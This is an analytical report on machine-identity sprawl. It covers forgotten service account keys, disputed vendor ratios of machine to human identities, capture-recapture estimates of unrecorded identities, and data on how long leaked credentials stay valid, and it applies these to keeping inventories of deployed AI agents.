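# Non-human identity sprawl as a precedent for losing track of deployed AI agents

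## What does it mean to lose track of a machine identity?

A non-human identity is an account or credential that lets software, rather than a person, access a system. Backup jobs, payment integrations and monitoring tools all need one, and large organizations tend to have many more of these identities than employees. An inventory is a current record of which identities exist, who owns each one, what it can reach and how to disable it. When identities multiply faster than anyone updates the inventory, security staff call the result sprawl. Companies are now also deploying AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, and these agents need the same kinds of accounts and keys. Some people in the security industry see sprawl as a precedent and expect organizations that lost track of their machine accounts to lose track of their agents too.

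### A key that outlives its project

The following case is invented but ordinary. A developer at a retailer has to copy each day's orders from a cloud database into a file for the finance team. The job runs at two in the morning, when nobody is around to log in, so the developer creates a service account, an account for a program to use. The developer gives it permission to read the orders database and downloads a key for it. Each night the export script uses the key to request an access token, presents the token to the database and copies the orders. Eight months later the finance team switches to another reporting system and the project ends. The developer leaves the company, and the IT department closes the developer's login and mailbox the same day. Nobody disables the service account or revokes its key, so a year later anyone with a copy of the key file can still read every order.

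An organization can lose track of a machine identity without any software fault. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys*, downloaded keys have no expiry time by default and stay valid until someone deletes them. Google Cloud advises against expiry times for production systems because an expired key can cause an accidental outage, and recommends that staff replace keys regularly instead. Most browsers also save new keys straight to the download folder, which can leave stray copies.

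The key file is a credential, a secret or token meant to prove an identity. An API key is a string that a program presents to use another program's application programming interface (API), the set of requests it accepts from other software. The key works for anyone who holds it, and for that reason *Back to the Future*, by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that static API keys do not prove identity at all. OAuth is a standard procedure for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. Someone approves a request, and a server issues an OAuth token for stated permissions, such as reading files. A certificate ties a cryptographic key to a name and has an expiry date, after which other systems should refuse it.

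A long-lived credential works until someone revokes it, while a short-lived one expires by itself. The nightly export uses a long-lived key to fetch short-lived access tokens, so the expiry of any one token protects very little while the key remains valid.

### Why nobody closes the account

The developer's login closed on time because an event triggered the closure. Google Cloud describes the usual joiner-mover-leaver routine for staff: the company creates an account when someone arrives, updates it when they change departments, and suspends or deletes it when they leave. A service account belongs to no particular employee, so a resignation does not affect it. Google Cloud suggests treating the account as part of the application or machine it serves, and disabling it as soon as either is retired.

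That sensible advice depends on somebody shutting the application down, which the retailer never did. People stopped opening the file, and the script may well still be running. The result is an orphaned identity, which still works although no person or team is responsible for it. GitGuardian's *OWASP Top 10 Non-Human Identity Risks* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, put "improper offboarding" first in its 2025 list for non-human identities. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, explains the entry by saying that access keys and service accounts usually last longer than they should.

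### Five things an inventory must record

The retailer's key is lost only in the sense that nobody can say whether anyone needs it. An administrator can still find its service account in the cloud console, see the account's permissions, and disable it.

Published lists of what to record about a machine identity overlap but differ. GitGuardian reduces the list to which identities exist, who owns them and what they can access. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed framework for governing the identities of AI systems, calls for a registry of each identity's owner, business purpose, creation date, access grants, associated systems and next review date. To keep control of an identity, an organization should know whether anything still uses it and how to revoke it, as well as its existence, owner and access. The organization can lose any one of these five facts while the others stay on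 record.

| The inventory must record | How the retailer could lose this alone |
|---|---|
| That the identity exists | The developer makes a second key for testing and registers only the main one |
| Who owns it | The contact named in the record has left the company |
| What it can reach | An administrator adds access to customer addresses and leaves the record as it was |
| Whether it is in use | Several applications share the account, and nobody knows which of them still run |
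| How to revoke it | An outside supplier issued the key, and nobody left at the retailer knows how to cancel it |

Recording any of the other facts in the table requires knowing that the identity exists. If nobody knows that the test key exists, nobody can record its owner, its use or how to revoke it. But someone can know that an identity exists without knowing any of the other facts.

Some of the five are much easier to recover than others. Software can read permissions directly from the system that enforces them, and Google Cloud offers reports of service accounts that have gone unused for 90 days. Ownership is harder to recover because software can report it only if someone recorded it. It can also be split between two roles. Microsoft distinguishes an agent's owner, who handles its technical administration, from its sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether it should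 continue. The retailer's developer held both roles, so the agent lost its owner and its sponsor when the developer resigned.

Use is also hard to interpret, because a key can be active without being needed. If the old export script still runs every night, its key looks active, and it would look just as active if a thief were using it. Use is even harder to interpret when several applications share one service account. Google Cloud's audit logs show which account read the data but not which application used the account, so an investigator may be unable to trace an action to the right program.

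When most companies in a survey admit they lack "full visibility" of their machine identities, they could have thousands of unknown keys or a complete list that doesn't record who owns each one, and these problems need different fixes.

### Agents, and what to count

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it plans, acts, observes the result and continues. Official descriptions are broader. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals, and calls on organizations to ensure that agents are "known, trusted, and properly governed". *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity (South, Nagabhushanaradhya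 and colleagues, 2025), defines agents as "identified and authorized software" that uses language models to interact with external resources. Read literally, that definition excludes the agents at issue here, which nobody has identified. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls them shadow agents, meaning agents that can use tools although the organization has not registered them and does not own or govern them.

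Suppose the retailer replaces its export script with an agent that checks orders against invoices. The agent's configuration is a written instruction, a choice of model and a list of tools. Each night one copy starts and runs until the work is done. This running copy is called an agent instance. To save time, it starts four more instances to search suppliers' emails. Instances that another agent starts to do part of its task are called sub-agents. The finance manager's authority passes to the agent and then to its sub-agents, and this sequence of grants is called a delegation chain.

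The agent has separate credentials for the orders database, the mail system and the accounting software, and the four sub-agents all use the mail credential. This arrangement is not unusual, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) mentions that a single agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud infrastructure and payment systems at once. One agent configuration may also run as thousands of simultaneous instances, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

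The retailer could count one agent (its configuration), three (its credentials), five (the instances that run each night) or 150 (the instances that run over a thirty-day month). All four counts are correct, so anyone who compares "the number of agents" at two companies, or in two surveys, has to ask what each one counted.

The effect of a shutdown also depends on whether it targets the run, the configuration or a credential. Ending tonight's run leaves all three credentials valid, and the next run still starts tomorrow. Deleting the configuration prevents further runs from it but leaves the credentials working, as in the original export case. Revoking the mail credential stops the four sub-agents from reading email, but the main agent can still query the database. Any unrelated program that shares the mail credential also loses access to email.

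Microsoft has built part of this separation into a product. Entra Agent ID, an addition to its service for managing company accounts, creates agents from a template called a blueprint. In Microsoft's example, a company uses a "Sales Assistant" blueprint to deploy separate agents for North America, South America, enterprise customers, smaller businesses and startups. Each agent gets its own account, called an agent identity. According to Microsoft, the agent identity holds the permissions and supplies the name in the audit log, while the blueprint holds the credentials. An administrator can therefore stop all the sales assistants at once by disabling the blueprint, but a thief who steals the blueprint's credentials endangers all of them.

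An agent identity in this sense is still an account, not a running copy. The North America assistant might be holding a hundred conversations under one name. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, would count roughly a hundred instances there, because they tie an instance to one user and one context window, the text the model is working from. Under their definition, even regenerating a chatbot's reply creates a new instance. They also note that existing identifiers are not this specific, since API tokens usually identify a user or a device, and user accounts only separate one user's activity from another's.

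Nobody has settled the level at which an inventory should track agents. Booth and colleagues asked the public whether the data attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The choice of level also affects coverage, the share of all running agents that an inventory or monitoring system includes. An inventory could list every configuration in the company and still have no entry for a sub-agent that ran last night.

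### The argument from precedent

According to Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl*, business units create agents to solve narrow problems, the agents multiply, and the security team loses track of them, much as identities once multiplied beyond what older ways of managing accounts could handle. Microsoft wants security leaders to be able to say how many agents exist, who created them, what they connect to and what data they can access. It concludes that "control does not exist" if the answers are unclear.

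Microsoft, which sells a product for this problem, warns that agents will sprawl as earlier identities did. In the product documentation, it recommends against giving agents the ordinary accounts that applications use, on the grounds that those accounts were designed for static, predictable programs and do not enforce a human sponsor. Both claims can be true, but the first supports using the record of earlier identities to predict what will happen with agents, while the second makes that record a less reliable guide. NIST, which has no such product to sell, also describes many of the identity problems in early agent deployments as the same ones that have troubled the field for decades.

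Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Organizations lose track of their machine identities.
2. AI agents resemble machine identities in the relevant respects.
3. Some plans for overseeing AI need a known set of agents.
4. So those plans are at risk.

The first two steps together imply that organizations will lose track of their agents, and the third makes this a problem for oversight. The "relevant respects" are whatever caused the earlier losses. If organizations lost track of keys because no event prompted anyone to revoke them, the question is what event closes an agent's access. If the cause was credentials that never expire, an agent that runs for ten minutes on a ten-minute credential is a poor match for the retailer's service account, however similar the two look in an access log.

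Chan and colleagues propose an oversight plan of this kind, in which each instance carries an identifier linked to information such as past incidents, safety certifications and the instance that created it. Suppose a user has one agent start many others, each of which tries to influence a different person. An investigator who finds one of them could follow the link back to the original and look for the rest from there. This works only for instances that have identifiers, and Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit instances without them, so coverage would be incomplete at the start.

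A plan that is "at risk" may still work. How much it suffers depends on how many agents are missing from the list and which ones. A list that omits a random tenth of a company's agents would still support a fair estimate of how its agents usually behave, but it would be far less useful for finding and stopping one particular agent. If the missing tenth includes the agents that can move money, the estimate of usual behaviour also offers little reassurance.

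## How many machine identities do organizations have, and how many do they not know about?

Security companies usually report the number of machine identities per person, and the figures range from 17 to almost 500. Nearly all of them come from companies that sell identity-security products. Some of these companies count the accounts in their customers' systems (telemetry), while others pay for surveys of security managers.

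### The published ratios

The lowest figure, 17 to 1, comes from Veza (2025), which analysed the access data its own software collects. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) gives customer averages of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts, or about 45 to 1. The highest telemetry figure is 144 to 1, from Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025).

One survey series dates back to 2018, according to *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025), a project page by Vanson Bourne, the research firm that runs the series for the security company CyberArk. Venafi quotes a ratio of 45 machine identities per human from the 2022 edition. The ratio had risen to 82 to 1 in CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) and to 109 to 1 in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), which continues the series. The claim of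 nearly 500 to 1 comes from the software company ManageEngine's own survey (2026).

Security Point Break's *The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer* (2026) reports that speakers at EIC, an industry conference, commonly put the ratio at 25 to 50, and that the consultancy KPMG put it at 80. Neither figure has a stated sample or method.

| Machine identities per person | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
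| 17 | Veza, December 2025 | Telemetry from large enterprises, covering millions of identities |
| 25 to 50 | EIC conference, 2026, via Security Point Break | Not stated |
| 45 | CyberArk, April 2022 | Survey of 1,750 IT security decision makers |
| 45, or 35 without outliers | Sysdig, March 2025 | Telemetry from customers' cloud accounts |
| 82 | CyberArk, April 2025 | Survey of 2,600 decision makers at organizations with at least 500 employees |
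| 109 | Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | Survey of 2,930 decision makers, March and April 2026 |
| 144 | Entro Security, first half of 2025 | Telemetry from customers, covering 27 million machine identities |
| Often over 100, "approaching 500" in some sectors | ManageEngine, January 2026 | Survey of 515 senior staff in the US and Canada, October 2025 |

The top ratio, approaching 500 to one, applies to unnamed sectors, not to a typical company. ManageEngine's announcement says that enterprises now manage a hundred times more machine than human identities, but Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure* reports that just under half of the surveyed organizations had ratios above 100. ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* (2026) attributes "more than 100 to one", "approaching 500 to one", and a finding that 12% of organizations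 have fully automated the management of these identities to February 2026 research by Obsidian Security. All three figures match those ManageEngine published a month earlier, so they probably come from the same survey.

The still larger ratio of 40,000 machine identities per human appears to be an arithmetic mistake. Sysdig (2025) used it in the headline announcing its report, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans Increasing Risk Seven-Fold* repeated it. Dividing the report's average number of service accounts by its average number of users gives 45. Subtracting one from the other gives 40,690, so someone seems to have published the difference as a ratio. A few unusual customers also inflate the averages, including one with more than 1.6 million unassigned service accounts. After Sysdig filtered out 11% of organizations, the averages fell to 152 users and 5,330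 service accounts, or 35 to 1.

### Why the figures disagree

The companies count different things. Sysdig's ratio uses only service accounts. Veza's definition also covers workloads (running programs), API keys, tokens and certificates, and Palo Alto Networks adds AI agents. The retailer's export job in the earlier example has one service account, a main key, a test key and a new access token every night. It has one identity if only accounts are counted, three if keys are included, and 33 if every token issued in a thirty-day month is also included.

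Short-lived workloads can make an even bigger difference. Sysdig found that 60% of containers (packaged programs that run in isolation) last a minute or less. Suppose a company starts one container every minute, gives each its own certificate and lets it stop a minute later. The company would count one identity in a snapshot but 1,440 in a full day's log. Neither Veza's announcement nor Entro's says whether its ratio counts identities at one moment or over a period.

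Counting the people is nearly as hard. Sysdig noticed that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had up to 67 times as many "users" as customers of Amazon's or Google's. Azure had added a user each time somebody signed in to a new application through Microsoft's login service, so one employee with Outlook, Word and a few other Office programs counted as seven people. The count is too low at the nearly 15% of organizations that have no user accounts connected to their cloud because their staff log in through an outside service. For these organizations, the number of machine identities per human user can't be calculated.

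In Veza's figures, the ratio of machine identities to people depends heavily on which people are counted. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* reports that 2,188 machine identities made up about 0.01% of Veza's total, which implies between 15 and 44 million machine identities, depending on the rounding. It also reports that 78,000 former employees made up 3% of all users, which implies about 2.6 million users, and that 3.8 million dormant accounts made up 38% of the users in company login systems, which implies 10 million. The ratio could be 17 to 1 with the smaller user count, but not much above 4 to 1 with the larger one.

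The samples also differ, and none is a random sample of organizations. Veza's customers are large enterprises, Sysdig's run much of their software in the cloud, and Entro's have bought a product for managing machine identities, perhaps because they have many.

Surveys reach beyond one seller's customers, but they depend on what respondents know. CyberArk's 2025 announcement describes machine identities as "mostly unknown and uncontrolled" within organizations, yet reports 82 of them per person. People who do not know how many machine identities they have can only guess, and averaging 2,600 guesses does not make the result reliable. CyberArk (2022) acknowledges this for a related question, saying it asked respondents "to estimate" how many applications and accounts each person used.

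The 2026 survey shows clearer signs of guesswork. Its 109 machine identities per person include 79 AI agents, which leaves 30 of all other kinds combined, compared with 82 of all kinds a year earlier. Either companies removed most of their older machine identities within a year, which Palo Alto Networks does not suggest, or respondents changed what they called an agent. A ratio of 79 agents per person would also mean 79,000 agents at a company with 1,000 staff. The respondents, about 86% of whom were senior managers or executives, expected human identities to grow by 56% over the next twelve months, which is too high for most of them to have meant as a hiring forecast.

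The telemetry figures alone run from 17 to 144, so guesswork explains only part of the spread. Tom Spring, the security journalist who founded Security Point Break, compares the conference's 25 to 50 with KPMG's 80 and writes that when the sellers cannot agree within a factor of three, "that's not a measurement". He also writes that money depends on these numbers. Oasis Security, which sells control over machine and agent access, raised $120 million in early 2026.

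The criticism of the ratios is fair. They measure different things in different places, so nobody should average them or use one to check another. But the sellers' disagreement is not evidence that machine identities are scarce. Spring accepts that the sprawl is real, and even by the lowest published figure, machine identities far outnumber people.

### How fast the numbers are growing

Entro's report appears to offer two growth rates. The ratio of machine to human identities rose from 92 to 1 in the first half of 2024 to 144 to 1 a year later, an increase of about 56.5%, which Entro rounds down to 56%. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure* (Cabra, 2025), an article by Entro's director of product marketing, applies the 56% to the ratio and a separate 44% to "NHI sprawl", a term it doesn't define. The most natural reading is that the number of machine identities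 grew by 44%.

If the 44% growth in machine identities and the 57% rise in the ratio of machine to human identities describe the same companies, their human accounts must have fallen by 8%. For example, a company with 1,000 people and 92,000 machine identities would have 132,480 machine identities after 44% growth, and its staff would have to fall to 920 for the ratio to reach 144. Entro's customers may have cut that share of their human accounts in a year. It is at least as likely that Entro gained customers with higher ratios, or that it averaged each customer's ratio instead of dividing one total by the other. In either case, the 57% rise would partly reflect which companies were in the sample.

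CyberArk's series has the advantage of using the same research firm, Vanson Bourne, throughout. The ratio grew by about 22% a year from 45 in 2022 to 82 in 2025, then by 33% in the year to 2026. However, Vanson Bourne says it keeps some questions from year to year and adjusts or replaces others. The sampling also changed. The 2025 survey covered organizations with at least 500 employees, while the 2026 report describes its sample by revenue, starting at about $10 million.

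A ratio can also stay the same while the number of identities grows. CyberArk's respondents in 2025 expected both human and machine identities to double within the year. If both had doubled, the ratio would have stayed at 82, but organizations would have had twice as many accounts to track.

The SANS Institute, a security training and research organization that does not depend on selling identity products, provides better evidence on the direction of change. In its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), 76% of organizations report growth in their non-human identities. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) gives 75% for the same survey and states that its sponsors had no part in the design, data collection or analysis. The survey reached over 500 security professionals, 85% of them in the United States, and the largest group worked at organizations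 with 100 to 1,000 employees.

The SANS question shows how widespread growth is but not how fast it is. An organization that added ten service accounts counts the same as one that tripled its total. The two measures are easy to confuse, even for publishers. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* (2026) presents the share of organizations reporting growth as a rate of growth. Palo Alto Networks seems to have made the reverse mistake with its own data. Its report says organizations expect machine identities to increase by 77%, while its blog post *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026) says 77% of organizations expect an increase.

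### How many are missing from the records

Even an exact ratio of machine identities to employees would not show how many identities an organization has lost track of. Two companies could each have 1,000 employees. The first has 144,000 machine identities, all created by a system that records an owner and a purpose for each. The second has 17,000, of which 5,000 appear in no record. The second company has a much bigger problem despite its much lower ratio.

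Surveys about visibility come closer to answering the question. Permiso, an identity-security company, surveyed 512 organizations and found that 46% had comprehensive visibility into all their identities, including human ones. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 84% of respondents thought their organization could at least moderately improve its awareness of what connectors and service accounts can access, but this question covered only accounts the organization already knew about. Neither result gives the share of identities that are unknown, so an organization without comprehensive visibility might be missing 1% of its identities or 60%.

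Survey answers also depend on who responds. ManageEngine found that 80% of top leaders believed their organization tracked dormant or orphaned machine accounts, while barely half of practitioners said it did. Practitioners work with the accounts, so their answer probably deserves more weight. But executives and senior managers dominate the Palo Alto Networks sample, and more than half of ManageEngine's respondents were directors or executives. If the gap between leaders and practitioners is typical, surveys like these overstate how much organizations know about their machine identities.

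Telemetry provides counts rather than opinions. Veza found 824,000 orphaned accounts, 8% of all the accounts it examined, with no human owner in the staff records. This figure measures lost ownership, but it cannot include accounts that are missing from every system connected to Veza's software.

Palo Alto Networks says in its blog post that a company's first full inventory is "usually a shock", but gives no figure for the typical gap. It advises security teams to start by tracking the percentage of their secrets that they have inventoried. This is sensible but hard to do, because they can't calculate the percentage without knowing the total number of secrets, including the ones nobody has found.

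### Estimating the unseen part from two lists

Ecologists face the same difficulty when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what fraction of the lake's fish they caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, works with any two overlapping lists of the same population.

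In an invented example, a company exports a list of 600 machine identities from its cloud console. It then searches its network logs for identities that have connected to something and finds 500, of which 300 are also on the first list.

Of the 500 identities in the logs, the export had caught 300, or 60%. If the export caught 60% of all identities, and not just of those in the logs, then its 600 entries are 60% of the total, and the total is 1,000. As a formula:

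estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (600 × 500) / 300 = 1,000

The two lists together hold 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 different identities, which leaves about 200 on neither list. The export alone covers 60% of the estimated total, and merging it with the logs raises coverage to 80%.

The usual formula gives a standard error of about 26, so if the assumptions hold, the true total very likely lies between 950 and 1,050. Whether they hold is a much larger source of uncertainty than chance.

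The estimate assumes that staff can match the lists correctly. If the export shows account names and the logs show key numbers, staff may miss some matches. Finding only 200 of the 300 would raise the estimate to 1,500. The estimate also assumes that the population stays the same. Logs covering a month will contain short-lived identities that were gone before the export, which also lowers the share that match and raises the estimate. A company would do best to leave such identities out and take both lists from the same period.

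The method also assumes that the lists are independent, so that an identity on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If neither source covers some identities, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose the company has another 400 identities on a supplier's platform that neither the cloud export nor the network logs cover. The true total is now 1,400, and 600 identities are on neither list. But the lists still contain 600 and 500 identities with an overlap of 300, so the company calculates the same total of 1,000. The problem is milder when some identities are just easier to find than others. A busy account in the main cloud environment tends to appear on both lists, which enlarges the overlap and makes the export look more complete than it is.

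Adding a third list, such as payment records for outside software, can show whether two of the lists tend to include the same identities, but it won't reveal identities missing from all three.

Most of the published figures come from simpler methods. Sysdig and Veza counted what their products could detect, while SANS and Palo Alto Networks ran surveys. None of the four describes comparing two independent lists to estimate what both had missed. A company could do this with records it already keeps, provided it treats the result as a minimum whenever both lists tend to miss the same kinds of credentials. Both are especially likely to miss forgotten credentials. For example, an unused key that an outside supplier issued years ago produces no network traffic and has no entry in the company's cloud console, so lists drawn from those two sources would both omit it.

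## How long do credentials stay live after people stop attending to them?

No published study appears to measure how fast an inventory of machine identities goes out of date. A company could measure this by confirming the owner, permissions and purpose of every identity on its list, waiting a year, and counting how many entries had become wrong.

The closest published figure is for former employees' tokens. Entro Security's *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* reports that companies never revoke 91% of them. Entro doesn't state how many tokens or companies it counted. It also combines customer data, surveys and other organizations' reports without making clear which produced the 91%. The unrevoked tokens might include some that had already expired. The figure suggests that cases like the retailer's forgotten key are common, but it gives no rate of loss over time.

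There are better data on how long leaked credentials keep working and how old the working keys in company accounts are. Both show how slowly organizations retire credentials, but that is only a rough guide to when they forget about them.

### How long leaked credentials keep working

GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, for keys, passwords and other secrets left in it. It can also test whether many types of secret work. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of the secrets that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

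Many of the people who leaked these secrets probably received a warning. GitGuardian runs a free service that emails developers as soon as it detects a secret in their code, and it sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025. But the developer who gets the email may not be able to revoke the key.

One of GitGuardian's headings wrongly describes the result as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022. The retest covered only secrets that had worked when GitGuardian first checked them, and most of the secrets it detects don't pass that check. When GitGuardian scanned Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, fewer than 9% of the 1.2 million secrets it found were verifiably valid. The size of the 2022 group is unclear. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) mentions an analysis of over 115,000 initially valid secrets, apparently from several years combined, and the 2026 edition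 gives no number. If the 2022 group was a large part of that total, random variation has little effect on the result, and the main uncertainty is what kinds of secrets the group contained.

GitGuardian also published the share of leaked credentials that were still valid, by the year they leaked. The last column below shows how much lower each year's share is than the next year's.

| Year of leak | Still valid | Fall from the following year's group |
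|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% | |
| 2024 | 70% | 9% |
| 2023 | 66% | 6% |
| 2022 | 64% | 3% |

If each group looks the way the next one will a year later, owners revoke 9% of the remaining live secrets in one year, 6% in the next, and 3% in the year after. If so, a secret that nobody fixes early will probably stay live for a very long time.

The share of secrets in the 2022 group that still worked fell from 70% to 64% during 2025, so owners revoked about 9% of the survivors (1 − 64/70 = 0.086). That is three times the 3% in the table, although both figures describe secrets that were on average about two and a half years old at the start and three and a half at the end. At 9% a year, half of the surviving secrets would stop working in about eight years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

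Rounding can't explain the gap. However the figures were rounded, the 2022 group lost at least 7% of its survivors, while the comparison between the 2023 and 2022 groups gives at most 4%.

The two readings disagree because owners dealt with the 2023 leaks faster. In January 2025 the 2022 leaks were about two and a half years old, and 70% of them still worked. When the 2023 leaks reached the same age a year later, only 66% did. Comparing leaks from neighbouring years therefore mixes the effect of age with other differences between the two sets of leaks.

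Those differences may come from the kinds of secret that people leaked. GitGuardian reports that cloud keys rose from just under 10% of the still-valid secrets for 2023 to almost 16% for 2024, while database credentials fell from over 13% to under 7%. In early 2024, GitHub also began blocking free users by default from publishing some easily recognized keys. A group of leaked secrets would stay valid longer if more of them were hard to replace, even if their owners' habits hadn't changed.

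The steady 9%, 6%, 3% sequence is therefore weak evidence that revocation slows down. The 2022 group gives better evidence, although it shows a milder slowdown. It lost 30% in its first two and a half years, or about 13% a year, and 9% in the following year. The slowdown is much sharper early on. GitGuardian's 2024 edition found that 90% of exposed secrets were still valid after five days. If owners had kept revoking 10% every five days, almost none would have survived a year.

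Verizon's yearly study of data breaches gives a much shorter figure. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) quotes the study's finding that the median time to remediate secrets found on GitHub was 94 days. GitGuardian calls this "very much in line" with its own research, but 77% of the 2025 leaks could hardly still be valid if owners fixed half of all leaks within 94 days. Verizon's chart covers 141 cases and shows how many days each took to fix, so it probably leaves out secrets that nobody fixed. If owners fix 30 out of 100 leaked keys, the median for those 30 could be 94 days while the other 70 stay live for years.

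Certificates, which expire automatically, seem to survive much less often. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys and matched 4.5% of them to trusted website certificates. About half of the matched keys, or roughly 22,500, had a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025 only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid, or about 12% if each key had one certificate. The researchers then emailed 600 organizations about the leaks, and fewer than 10% responded. The remaining certificates were all revoked only after the researchers contacted the authorities that issue them.

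### What owners do after a warning

GitGuardian tested the 2022 secrets a year apart, so its results show little about how owners react to a warning. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) checked credentials every day in *Keys on Doormats*. They searched the home pages of about 10 million websites, as a browser loaded them in September 2025, for keys to 14 services, including Amazon's cloud and the payment company Stripe. They tested each possible key with a harmless request that showed only whether the service accepted it, and 1,748 credentials worked.

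A search of older copies of the same pages, going back up to five years, showed that these keys had been public for an average of 12 months. The longest had been public for 60 months, the limit of the search.

This average is hard to interpret because the sample includes only keys that still worked in September 2025. A sample taken on one date over-represents long exposures. Suppose one site exposes a different key every month and removes each after a month, while another leaves one key up all year. On any given day a researcher would find one key of each kind, although 12 of the year's 13 exposures were short. The average also understates how long keys stay exposed, because none of the exposures had ended and their average full length will be more than 12 months.

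In the follow-up, which gives clearer results, Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails asking website owners and outside suppliers to revoke the keys and remove them from their pages. More than half bounced, but the warnings reached the 1,727 sites in the analysis. The researchers then checked the pages and keys daily for two weeks, and once more after almost six months.

| | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
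|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials still on web pages | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Credentials that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The two rows start from different totals, probably because three services blocked the researchers' requests to test keys.

Owners took down half of the exposed credentials within two weeks but revoked only 26%. Taking a key off a page doesn't cancel it, and anyone who copied it earlier can keep using it. The same problem affects published code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for AI agents, reports on 107 code projects whose owners had deleted leaked credentials after a warning. The same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

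Many of the removals also didn't last. The number of credentials on web pages rose from 706 on day 14 to 1,019 on day 172, or 73% of the original total. Demir and colleagues think developers exposed these keys again by accident, since the number of working keys kept falling over the same period. This is plausible because many of the keys had reached the pages through software that automatically packages a site's code, and the next release could put a deleted key back. The crawler may also have failed to load some pages properly on day 14, which would have made that day's count too low.

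Revocation slowed sharply after the first two weeks. Owners revoked 26% of the working keys in the first 14 days, then 24% of the rest over the next 158 days. After almost six months, 56% of the keys still worked. This is stronger evidence of a slowdown than GitGuardian's comparison between years, because the researchers followed the same keys throughout. But the emails, including a reminder after one week, may have caused the early burst of revocations.

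The effect of the emails themselves is less certain. Demir and colleagues compare the 50% removal with a normal rate of about 10% a month, but they took that rate from the history of keys that were all still live in September 2025. It can't be an ordinary removal rate because it leaves out keys that had already gone by then.

Even a security organization can overlook exposed credentials for months without an outside warning. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) describes how a contractor published dozens of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's internal credentials on GitHub. They stayed there for almost six months before KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, alerted the agency.

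### How old the keys in company accounts are

Most keys never leak, so leaked ones can't show how old an ordinary company's keys are. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) is more useful here. Datadog sells cloud monitoring software, and the report's November edition uses data from thousands of customer organizations, most of it collected in September.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Amazon Web Services (AWS) users with an access key over three years old rose from 20% to 30%. For Google Cloud service accounts, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. For applications registered in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's account system, it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13% in 2026.

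These percentages cover only accounts with a key. For AWS, Datadog counted users with at least one active key and used the age of each user's oldest active key. For Google Cloud, it counted enabled service accounts with an active key, excluding those that Google manages. For Entra, it counted applications with an active password credential. "Active" means that the key would work, even if it has gone unused for years. Some AWS users are people, so the AWS figure isn't purely about machine identities.

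Since accounts without keys don't count, a company's share of old keys can rise while it is cleaning up. Suppose 1,000 of its AWS users have keys, and 200 of those keys are over three years old. The company moves 380 newer programs to short-lived credentials and deletes 20 of the old keys. It now has 180 old keys but only 600 users with keys, so the share has risen from 20% to 30%. Growing use of login methods that need no stored key could explain part of Datadog's increase in the same way.

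Datadog's earlier editions also reported the share of keys over one year old, which was flat or falling in the two years for which figures are available. Scoop's *Datadog’s State Of Cloud Security 2024 Finds Room For Improvement* (2024) gives shares of 60% for AWS, 62% for Google Cloud and 46% for Entra. A year later, Datadog reported 59%, 55% and 40%. By contrast, the share of very old keys grew in AWS and Google Cloud between 2023 and 2026.

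The AWS figures fit the idea that old keys are harder to get rid of. If companies retired keys of every age at the same rate, and the number of new keys grew steadily or not at all, then the 59% of AWS users with a key over one year old would imply about 21% with a key over three years old (0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59). The actual figure for 2026 was 30%, though a recent slowdown in key creation could also explain the difference.

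The decline for Entra is less certain than the two increases. The 2026 chart shows Entra falling over the two years from 2024, but SecurityBrief Australia, covering the 2025 edition, reported that keys over three years old had become more common in cloud environments since 2024 and mentioned no exception for Microsoft.

Cabra reports that among Entro's customers, 7.5% of cloud machine identities are between five and ten years old, and over 2% of active secrets are more than ten years old. Cabra compares these ages with human employees' median job tenure of 3.9 years. Many of the people who created these identities have probably left their jobs, but Entro doesn't report how many of the identities have a current owner.

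### How the number of live keys builds up

Modat's *Mopping up after leaky buckets* reports that new leaks from cloud storage appeared faster than researchers could alert the companies responsible for the old ones, although almost 100 organizations did act on the alerts.

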